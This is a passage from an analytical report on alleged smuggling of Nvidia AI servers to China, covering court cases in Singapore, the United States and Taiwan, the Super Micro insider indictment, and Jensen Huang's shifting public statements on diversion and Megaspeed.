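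### Buyers who claimed to be the users, or to have found them

Singapore's prosecutors have charged fraud rather than an export offence. The alleged victims are the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that three executives of the Aperia Group, which consists of three Singapore companies, allegedly conspired to tell those suppliers that one of the group's companies would be the end user. The alleged false statements date from November 2023 to February 2025. A man linked to a fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out.

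Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro went to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia. The authorities say the servers most likely contained items under US export control. Their final destination is still uncertain, but prosecutors don't need to establish it to prove fraud, because the offence is lying to the supplier. A conviction would therefore establish that Aperia deceived its suppliers, but might not establish whether any server reached China.

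In November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The charges allege that Shi consented to money laundering by those companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Singapore has now charged five people and six companies in the case.

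Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges against them. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) quotes their lawyers asking for the "regulatory flux" of the period to be considered. That may help to explain confusion about which exports needed a licence, but it is a weaker answer to the accusation of misstating who would use the servers. Prosecutors also say that Wei put more than S$38 million of the proceeds into a house. If so, intermediaries' profits were large enough to weigh against any fear of being caught.

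Aperia would have been hard to catch with a desk check, because one of its companies had "Cloud Services" in its name and cloud companies routinely buy servers. A seller would have needed to visit the data centre. If the 917 servers held eight accelerators each, they would have drawn roughly seven megawatts, and a visitor could have checked whether the building had enough power and cooling to run them.

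In the American case against Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, by contrast, sellers' checks apparently worked. This is the case with the invented Thai buyers and the failed $170 million order for 750 servers, about 600 of which allegedly contained accelerators that needed a licence for China. Gerut reports that after one company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, the group tried to order another 500 servers, and that deal also failed.

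Authorities say messages in the court records show the three men discussing how to convince sellers' compliance teams that the users were in Thailand. Kelly allegedly told English that another company had a legitimate-looking website with pitch decks and financial records, and English allegedly replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. When Kelly drafted a pitch that mentioned buyers in China, Zheng allegedly told him to delete the references because they would attract the US government's attention. The group evidently expected the sellers to run checks that would take some effort to get past.

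Police arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and a court held him without bail. Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The three are accused of conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls, and as of May prosecutors had until June to bring formal charges. Nvidia's spokesperson told Gerut that the company's due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. That may be true of this case or another, but the company that blocked the 750-server order has not been named.

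### Resellers near Los Angeles

Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, was a working reseller in City of Industry, California. Its website offered many Super Micro servers and one from Dell, and the company appears to have resold several Nvidia products, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers through Earthmade, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and reexported them to China, using false documents that named acceptable users and destinations.

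Agents arrested Lui, a California man, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate export law, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the GPUs only as "U.S.-manufactured", but Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* identifies them as Nvidia's. Prosecutors have not said who made the servers.

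Kovar reports that, according to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies have no use for AI servers, and under BIS guidance a freight forwarder listed as the final destination is a red flag. But the money went to Earthmade, so its supplier may never have known where it came from.

One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers. When Kovar phoned Earthmade after the arrest, the call went to a recorded greeting in which a man's voice said "Greg". That proves little about the company's size in 2024, but if it was small, its orders would have stood out in a server maker's sales figures, and the server maker could have asked who was buying so many machines from Earthmade.

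Prosecutors in Los Angeles brought a similar case in August 2025. They accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, of exporting accelerators to China through their company, ALX Solutions, from October 2022 to July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice said the charge, a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in prison. A magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang.

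EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* notes that the paperwork in a Los Angeles case looked valid when the goods left, because shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time. Customs officers had no reason to stop the crates unless they suspected that the stated destination was false. Now that BIS requires a licence for both countries, an unlicensed shipment to Kuala Lumpur is suspicious in itself. A smuggler could still claim the exemption for buyers with American headquarters, or tell the supplier, as Hao Global did, that the goods would stay in the United States.

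### Which schemes reach a court

Court records are good evidence of how a scheme worked. To convict, prosecutors have to prove who bought the hardware, what the buyer told the seller, and where the hardware went, so they collect invoices, messages and bank transfers that no journalist could get. They have much less reason to record what the seller failed to ask, because a seller's carelessness is not part of the buyer's crime and a deceived seller makes a better witness than a negligent one. Lenovo said the court documents showed that a customer had falsified its "identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". That is consistent with careful checks that failed to detect the lies, and also with checks that consisted only of recording Hsu's answers.

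The records cover only detected schemes, so they can't show how common each method is. Some schemes came to light by luck. In the Houston case, agents received information about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, and Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip. Earthmade's exports might have looked like deliveries to Malaysia if an alleged co-conspirator had not told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that the Houston scheme, run from inside the United States, raises the question of how many more there are like it.

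American agents are also most likely to find hardware that passes through the United States. In Tampa, Houston and both Los Angeles cases, the alleged smugglers had companies in the United States and exported from there, where agents can search a warehouse or detain a crate at an airport. They have no such opportunity when a server goes from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia and then disappears. These cases therefore do not show that most diversion begins with a shell company in Florida or Texas.

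The cases are also out of date by the time they become public. The chips that prosecutors specify are mostly A100s, H100s and H200s, not the newer Blackwell chips. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer, told Gerut that most such investigations take years.

Juries have not yet heard several of the allegations, and some may fail at trial. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, including Super Micro's, and reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not say which case that ruling came from. Judge Hoyt's order in Houston instead concerned what the government had to disclose to the defence. Courts commonly exclude evidence because of how investigators obtained it, so such a ruling can cause a prosecution to fail without showing that the hardware stayed out of China.

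### What Nvidia could have seen

For this comparison, the first buyer is whoever bought from the server maker or through an official distribution channel.

| Case | Where the alleged deception began | Was the first buyer plausible? | Would checking the first buyer have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Bitworks's sales to Janford Realtor | Yes, a real distributor | No, but a check on Janford would have |
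| Houston | Hao Global's orders from Lenovo | No | Probably |
| English, Kelly and Zheng | The orders for 750 and 500 servers | Only with invented users | Yes, one seller's controls blocked the first order |
| Singapore | Aperia's orders from three server makers | Yes, on paper | Only with a visit to the data centre |
| Earthmade and ALX Solutions | The companies' own purchases or exports | Only as resellers | Not without checking their customers too |

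Hao Global's order was the clearest missed opportunity to detect diversion. The company agreed to buy $160 million of hardware despite having hardly any assets, so a credit check would have raised the question of who was really paying. A call to the supposed Thai user, on a number that Hsu had not supplied, might have settled it. Lenovo could have made both checks, but Nvidia could have done so only if Lenovo had told it about the order.

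Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that Nvidia could do perfect due diligence and still not be to blame if a server builder did none. Legally, that is close to right if Nvidia has heard nothing about the buyer. But Nvidia chooses its server makers and could require them, as a condition of supply, to name their large buyers. Nvidia told The Wire China that it mainly sells to well-known partners that work with it to ensure compliance. The Houston case shows that a partner's reputation gives little protection when the partner's own customer is lying.

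Giving Nvidia the names would not have been enough by itself, since it would have received the same false name that Lenovo did. Sharing names helps only when Nvidia knows something the server maker doesn't, as it might well have in the Houston case. A company in Thailand that could use 2,400 accelerators would be a large customer for the region, and Nvidia's salespeople there would probably have heard of it or found it strange that they hadn't.

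In the Singapore case, Nvidia was better placed than any of the alleged victims to check the buyer's claims. Aperia allegedly told three competing server makers, Dell, Super Micro and Asus, that it was the end user. None of them could see what Aperia was ordering from the others. All three install Nvidia's accelerators, so if Nvidia had asked them for their customers' names, it could have added up Aperia's orders and compared the total with the data centre space Aperia actually had.

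Resellers are harder to catch than front companies, because Nvidia could have checked Bitworks or Earthmade and found a real business that dealt in the right kind of product. Someone would have had to ask for the names of their customers and verify those too. This would have been easy in the Tampa case, where the customer was a realty company. But Earthmade allegedly had prepared false documents naming acceptable users, and only a check in Malaysia after delivery could have shown that the servers weren't there.

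## The Super Micro case and the Taiwan indictment

Most of the smugglers described so far were outsiders who had to lie to the companies selling the servers to get their orders approved. Prosecutors in New York and Taiwan have also accused insiders, including a co-founder of Super Micro and a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office. Both companies had rules meant to catch diversion, and the accused allegedly knew how to get around them. Neither company is a defendant in the American case, and the nine accused in Taiwan are all individuals.

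### The sales to Company-1

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging three people with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded Super Micro in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

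The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the alleged scheme in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang, both on the seller's side, allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers from Super Micro. Prosecutors call the buyer only "Company-1". Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the three men and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

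Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In their announcement, prosecutors put a value on the diverted goods only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. For the whole period, they said only that "massive quantities" went there, though news reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the value smuggled. The AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, which may explain the rush that spring.

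### How the checks failed

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds removed. Prosecutors say Chang also worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data centre space.

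In August 2025, Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers in Company-1's possession, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas, staged in a rented warehouse after the real servers had left for China. According to the indictment, as quoted by the local news station KEYT, one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. Sun allegedly supplied photos and videos of the staged servers instead.

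A good replica could have fooled even an honest auditor, but the auditor should have asked why so many servers were sitting unused in a warehouse. Servers in the other American cases cost between $227,000 and $281,000 each. At those prices, 2,107 of them would be worth roughly $480 million to $590 million, and they lose value quickly as newer chips come out. A company that had bought them to use or rent out would want them running as soon as possible. Data centres do open late, which could have innocently explained the delay, and the false leases may have been meant to support that explanation. But an auditor who found half a billion dollars' worth of idle hardware had good reason to visit the data centre named in the lease.

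The auditors could also have chosen a few machines at random and switched them on. If a share *p* of the servers are dummies, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If half of the machines were dummies, a sample of ten would catch the fraud 99.9% of the time, but if only one in ten was a dummy, the auditors would need to check 44 to reach 99%. The auditors must also pick the sample themselves and want to find fraud, and neither would be true if the buyer had arranged for a friendly auditor.

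The US Commerce Department came to inspect in December 2025. EconoTimes reports that a recording from 18 December, the day before the inspection, allegedly captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Super Micro's auditors had already seen some of the same dummies. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing Company-1 and answered the officer's questions.

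It is unclear whether the officer believed any of this. Charles Liang, Super Micro's chief executive, wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026) that the scheme had deceived "both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". Prosecutors say only that the men were trying to pass the inspection. The indictment came three months later, so the government may already have been suspicious.

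Super Micro had missed an earlier chance to discover the alleged scheme. In 2024, while the scheme was allegedly running, the board investigated the company's conduct, including its exports, after its auditor, EY, abruptly resigned. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the board member in charge reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Nobody has said whether Company-1's orders were among the 11, but a review of the paperwork might have cleared them anyway, since the men had allegedly falsified it.

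Super Micro's management structure also worked against compliance. Its chief financial officer, David Weigand, was also its chief compliance officer (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*). Nobody has accused Weigand of knowing about the scheme, but as finance chief he was responsible for the company's sales figures, and a hold on a customer as big as Company-1 would have hurt them. Liaw, who allegedly wanted the holds lifted, was a founder and a director, so a mid-level compliance officer would have found it very hard to refuse him.

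### Sun's plea, Liaw's trial and the open investigations

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket that Freifeld cites. He admitted to the three conspiracies prosecutors had charged him with in March and to a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which doesn't fit the docket unless the parties signed or filed a document after the hearing. Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. He is under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

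Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro and argued that the company's documents could help the defence. The trial seems to have been delayed again, since EconoTimes gives his next court date as 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and remains at large. Sun's plea doesn't prove the case against either man, but his testimony could be important because prosecutors say he dealt with both of them and with a broker for the Chinese buyers.

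Super Micro has cut ties with all three and says it was a victim. In August 2026, it announced the results of a second board investigation by the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, with forensic accountants from AlixPartners. Supermicro (2026) reported that the investigators found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme, and did not find that the company had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". It added that the compliance staff had acted in good faith and that the company had disciplined or dismissed several employees in sales, technical support and business development.

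Those findings could be accurate even if every allegation in the indictment is true. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a member of senior management until March. Prosecutors allege sales to Company-1, which passed the servers on, rather than direct sales to China.

The American authorities are still investigating Super Micro. Gerut reports that the grand jury's subpoena covers the company's compliance programme and internal controls as well as Liaw's alleged conduct, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, BIS and foreign authorities have also sent subpoenas or inquiries. Six days after the indictment became public, an investor filed the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) against Super Micro, Liang and Weigand in California.

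### The senators' letters

Nvidia initially responded to the indictment by saying that it maintains strict compliance measures, the news agency UNB reported. On 23 March 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They asked him to pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and to have BIS renew none until it had checked the end users in person. They also wanted future licences for Southeast Asian intermediaries to include end-user commitments that outsiders could audit, and called for an investigation into whether Nvidia's leaders had misled officials by playing down diversion.

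Pausing licences would have had little effect on a buyer like Company-1 if it was in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because most sales there needed no licence at the time. The November rule has made the proposal for auditable commitments more practical.

The senators also argued that Nvidia's due diligence "cannot be waived or outsourced". They wrote that if Nvidia had failed to detect diversion by customers in Southeast Asia, it was "extremely implausible" that it could police chips sold directly to China. The worry is reasonable, but the inference is not that strong. In the alleged scheme, Company-1 bought from Super Micro, and the conspirators deceived Super Micro's compliance team. Prosecutors have not said what Nvidia knew about Company-1. When Nvidia sells under licence to a named Chinese buyer, it knows who the buyer is, although it may still have trouble finding out what the buyer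 does with the chips.

Warren wrote again on 1 June, to Nvidia's general counsel and the chair of its audit committee, in a letter also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked whether the audit committee had evaluated Nvidia's customer checks and post-sale monitoring since the indictment, and whether it had used outside auditors. She also pointed out that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner. Nvidia had milder options than dropping Super Micro, which would have punished many legitimate customers for what three people allegedly did. For example, it could have held back chips for Super Micro's large Southeast Asian orders until someone independent had visited the buyers.

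### The Nvidia manager in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. One was a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office surnamed Chang, who is not the Steven Chang of the American case. The Next Web (2026) calls this the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over chip smuggling. The others include two sales managers from Super Micro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor.

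Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the controls the defendants allegedly evaded. Buyers of B300 servers had to be on Nvidia's whitelist and document the end user and end use, which Nvidia and Super Micro would both verify. Buyers could not resell the servers. For any order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies had to inspect the site.

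These rules gave Nvidia some view past its direct customers. Super Micro was selling the servers, but Nvidia had a say in who could buy them and was supposed to send people to look at the building. Prosecutors described the rules for B300 servers, and it's unclear whether similar ones covered the H100, H200 and B200 servers that Company-1 bought. If they did, Nvidia's staff should have visited Company-1 as well. The American prosecutors' announcement mentions no such visit.

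The buyer in Taiwan was a server dealer, Flying Tiger Technology. Prosecutors say the two men who ran it got onto the whitelist by undisclosed means and planned to resell the servers at a profit. They ordered 130, supposedly for a data centre belonging to Chief Telecom, which rents out space for servers. Chief Telecom didn't have enough electricity or bandwidth for that many, and the defendants allegedly knew it. A B300 server draws around 14 kilowatts, so 130 would need nearly two megawatts before cooling. A site visit should have exposed the shortfall.

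According to prosecutors, Nvidia's manager asked the company to approve the order and claimed that the required verification had been done. Super Micro then agreed to the sale. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) quotes prosecutors calling him the "key figure" responsible for "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs". Prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for him and three others.

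The 130 servers were to be delivered in three transactions. Flying Tiger had received two servers when its original customer proved unable to pay, and Albatron's chief executive allegedly introduced a Chinese buyer. The next 64 also went to Chinese buyers. One of Super Micro's sales managers allegedly told the other that he knew the sale was illegal and agreed to share the proceeds. Of these 66 servers, 50 went through Indonesia and 16 went directly to China. Of the final 64, eight reached China through Japan and Hong Kong, and the Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56. A total of 74 servers allegedly reached China, containing 592 accelerators if each held the usual eight. Prosecutors say that the head of Flying Tiger, whom they are still looking for, made more than $21.2 million from them, or about $286,000 per server.

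The published accounts leave some doubt about how much the Nvidia manager knew. He allegedly vouched for an inspection that had not taken place, but in Focus Taiwan's account, the first Chinese buyer appears only after Nvidia had approved the order. Prosecutors say, however, that Flying Tiger's men planned from the start to export the servers. Neither Focus Taiwan nor AP reports that the manager received any money. He may have been a conspirator, as prosecutors believe, or he may have vouched for the inspection just to close a sale. Either would be a serious failure of Nvidia's controls, but only a conspirator would have known that he was helping to supply China.

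Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities "to help them resolve the allegations as quickly as possible". Super Micro told AP that the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with investigators. According to the trade paper Digitimes, the company had described itself in July as a cooperating party rather than a target, and had said that individual employees, whom it had suspended, were responsible for any misconduct (Chen (2026), in *Supermicro*).

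The charges in the main case, which are for forgery and breach of trust rather than for breaking an export rule, fit that account. Breach of trust is a crime against the person or company whose affairs the offender was supposed to look after, so prosecutors are treating the employers as victims. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that prosecutors even credited Nvidia and Super Micro with "rigorous internal control procedures". A court can convict the employees without deciding whether those procedures were any good. If one manager's word was enough to release 130 servers, the procedures probably needed to be stricter.

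### Whether an audit by Nvidia would have done better

In the case of Company-1, an audit by Nvidia would have had the advantage of independence from Liaw, who could pressure Super Micro's compliance staff but had no authority over Nvidia's. If Nvidia had imposed its own hold on chips for Company-1's orders, the conspirators would have had to deceive or corrupt people at a second company. Nvidia's engineers also know its hardware better than anyone, so they would be hard to fool with a replica if they insisted on switching it on.

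The Taiwan case is evidence against expecting too much from this. Nvidia had its own check, but the person who reported it as complete was allegedly in on the scheme. Super Micro seems to have relied on Nvidia's approval, and two of its own sales managers were allegedly involved as well. Requiring both companies to inspect should make the system safer, since smugglers have to get past each of them, but the second check adds much less than the first if one company takes the other's word for it or if people at both are working together.

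Nvidia also has much the same incentive as Super Micro to let sales go through, and the inspectors under the rules in Taiwan included sales staff. Government inspectors have no such incentive, but the defendants allegedly tried to deceive them with the same dummies.

Who can overrule the auditor and what the auditor inspects seem to matter more than who employs the auditor. Super Micro's staff were right to put holds on Company-1's shipments, and those holds might have prevented the diversion if lifting them had required someone outside sales. By the time of the August audit, the servers from the spring were allegedly in China, so even a perfect audit would have discovered the loss too late to undo it, though it could still have stopped later sales. In Taiwan, the useful check was an inspection before delivery, with measurements of the available power that a second person could verify. An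 independent auditor could do this for Nvidia, Super Micro or both, if the auditor's fee did not depend on the sale.

A rule that covers every order of more than eight servers would require so many site visits that companies would be tempted to treat them as a formality. A higher threshold would allow better inspections, but smugglers could split their orders to stay below it unless Nvidia added up each buyer's purchases across all the server makers.

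### Liability for an employee's crime

Super Micro may still be liable, even though Liang has said it was a victim. Under American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of liability in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. A company policy against the crime is not a complete defence. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the appeals court that covers Manhattan upheld the conviction of a shipping company whose crew had dumped oily waste at sea and falsified records. The court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the company lacked effective compliance procedures.

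On the facts alleged, Liaw's conduct could meet that test. Selling servers was his job, and the sales brought Super Micro about $2.5 billion in revenue. The US attorney at the time, Jay Clayton, said that the men had acted "all to drive sales and generate revenues". Super Micro could answer that people who stage fake servers to fool their employer's auditors are acting against the employer. That fairly describes how the men treated the compliance team, but Super Micro still received the revenue.

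Prosecutors can decline to charge a company even when they have grounds to. Justice Department policy tells them to consider, among other things, how senior the wrongdoers were, how good the compliance programme was, and whether the company cooperated. Super Micro's cooperation counts in its favour, but Liaw's seat on the board counts against it. The grand jury's interest in the compliance programme suggests that prosecutors have not decided whether to charge the company.

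BIS would have an easier case because it does not have to prove wilfulness. If one of Super Micro's directors knew from the beginning that the servers were going to China, the company would struggle to claim that it was deceived, since his knowledge can count as the company's. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transactions, which would be just over $1 billion for $510 million worth of servers.

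Nvidia is further from liability. Its manager worked for its Taiwanese unit, and an American parent company is not automatically responsible for what a foreign subsidiary's employee does. BIS would also need to show that the manager knew a violation was coming, and the Taiwanese allegations are much clearer about the missing inspection than about what he knew of the Chinese buyers. But Nvidia now has a public warning that a single employee may be able to push an order through its approval process. If this happened again and Nvidia had not changed the process, BIS could argue that the company consciously disregarded the risk.

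## What Nvidia has said, and what it knew about Megaspeed

In most of the cases so far, somebody lied to Nvidia or to a company that sold its chips. Megaspeed is a harder case for Nvidia. Nvidia certified the company as a cloud provider, visited its data centres, learned that the US government was investigating it, and later stopped selling to it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no charges against it are public. Even if Megaspeed is innocent, its dealings with Nvidia are the best available evidence of how Nvidia responded to warnings about a large customer.

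### Nvidia's defence

Huang set out most of Nvidia's defence in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He wrote that the government makes policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. To his knowledge, the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. He said Nvidia has a global team that evaluates sales and looks for red flags, but he had come to recognise that smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone. According to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026), he had told House members two days earlier that the chips go into computers, and the computers into data centres and cloud services, with "too many points of leakages" along the way.

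Once a server maker has bought a board, Nvidia no longer owns it and has no legal duty to track it. Hao Global's false orders, for instance, went to Lenovo, a server maker. If somebody diverts the finished server two sales later, Nvidia has no shipping papers for it and no right to enter the building where it is supposed to be. Unlike a government, Nvidia can't search a crate or subpoena a bank.

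In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia can also argue that it acted before the government did. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, even though Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter about it. The Commerce Department had been examining Megaspeed since 2024. If investigators who could legally demand records did not think they had enough to restrict the company, it seems harsh to blame a supplier for not acting sooner. A supplier that dropped every customer under investigation would also punish some innocent ones.

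Huang's statement to senators is weak because it covers only what he believed Nvidia believed. Knowledge under the EAR is broader than belief, and a company can ignore repeated warning signs without ever believing that its customer is a smuggler. Huang's statement could therefore be true even if Nvidia broke the law.

### From "no evidence" to an admission

By early May 2025, Nvidia had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, software for confirming where accelerators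 are, so its earlier claim seems to have meant that it had not yet built a way to track them.

"There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang said in Taipei on 17 May 2025, according to Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*. He argued that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could put one in a backpack, and that customers police themselves because they want to keep buying.

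The argument about weight was weak even then. The two-ton system, with as many as 72 accelerators, was Nvidia's newest product, but the hardware in the court cases is mostly boards and servers with eight accelerators each. A courier collected Hao Global's hardware from a warehouse, and smugglers who use freight companies don't need to carry anything themselves. The argument about self-policing assumes that buyers expect to be caught, but they are less likely to expect that if the supplier can't track the goods.

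Prosecutors now allege that at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, in the weeks before Huang spoke. They did not make this allegation publicly until March 2026, so it doesn't show that he was lying. But there was already evidence of diversion, though not proof, when he spoke. Singapore had charged three people over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and Reuters and other news organisations had documented a continuing flow of chips into China.

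One of Nvidia's two claims also weakens the other. If the company can't see where its chips go, it has no reason to expect evidence of diversion to reach it, so the absence of such evidence means little. The claim that there was no evidence was still useful, because the AI Diffusion Rule aimed in part to stop diversion and was less necessary if there was none. Trump had just decided to cancel the rule, and Huang welcomed the decision.

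Huang repeated the claim in November 2025, the same month American agents arrested the four Tampa defendants. Nvidia says it had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then.

Senator Warren also challenged these statements in a letter of 1 June 2026 to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and the chair of its audit committee, and asked for answers by 18 June. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026), she contrasted the "no evidence" statement, and Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero", with the American prosecutions. Huang's figure may have been right for Nvidia's own lawful sales, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that no new Nvidia chips were reaching Chinese companies.

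Warren wrote to the audit committee because the statements matter to shareholders too. US securities law generally punishes a company that knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about something important. What Huang knew in 2025 therefore matters both for the chips Nvidia sold and for what he told the public about them. At the December hearing, Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors, and "perhaps" to regulators (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

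By then, hardly anyone in government was defending the old claim. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on CNN that China appeared to have obtained the chips, based on the facts alleged in the indictment of the Super Micro insiders, which his former office had brought. CNN also found at least six blacklisted Chinese universities that said they had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Geraghty (2026) recounts both in *All the Claims from Jensen Huang and Nvidia That Don’t Add Up*.

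Huang changed his position over three days. On 1 December 2026 he answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours before the leaders of two House committees. He said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. The majority complained that he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted that some chips had gone to China. The two parties agree on the substance of his testimony. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) treated it as a reversal.

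Two days later he said so in public, telling senators that he did, "regretfully", believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasts his old confidence with his new uncertainty. In the House interview he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

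His wording about Megaspeed also changed. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wrote in his prepared statement for the House that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". For the Senate, he wrote that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that media reports had since raised more questions. The later version describes only what he used to think. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when Warren then pressed him on the old denials, he returned to the present tense, saying "It was not a lie" because he believes Megaspeed did not divert chips.

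This was a weak answer, because in May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of any diversion, by anyone. His broader explanation is that he spent three decades on engineering and only recently came to see Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly. That may well explain why he paid little attention to diversion, but not why he was so sure. If he hadn't looked into it, he could have said he didn't know.

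### Megaspeed as a customer

Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia AI chips, according to *Nvidia lawyer contradicts CEO, says former Megaspeed executive sought job*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. It is unclear how much it bought from Nvidia and how much from server makers. Huang told the House committees that he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, or what due diligence Nvidia had done. He had thought the company had "good operations".

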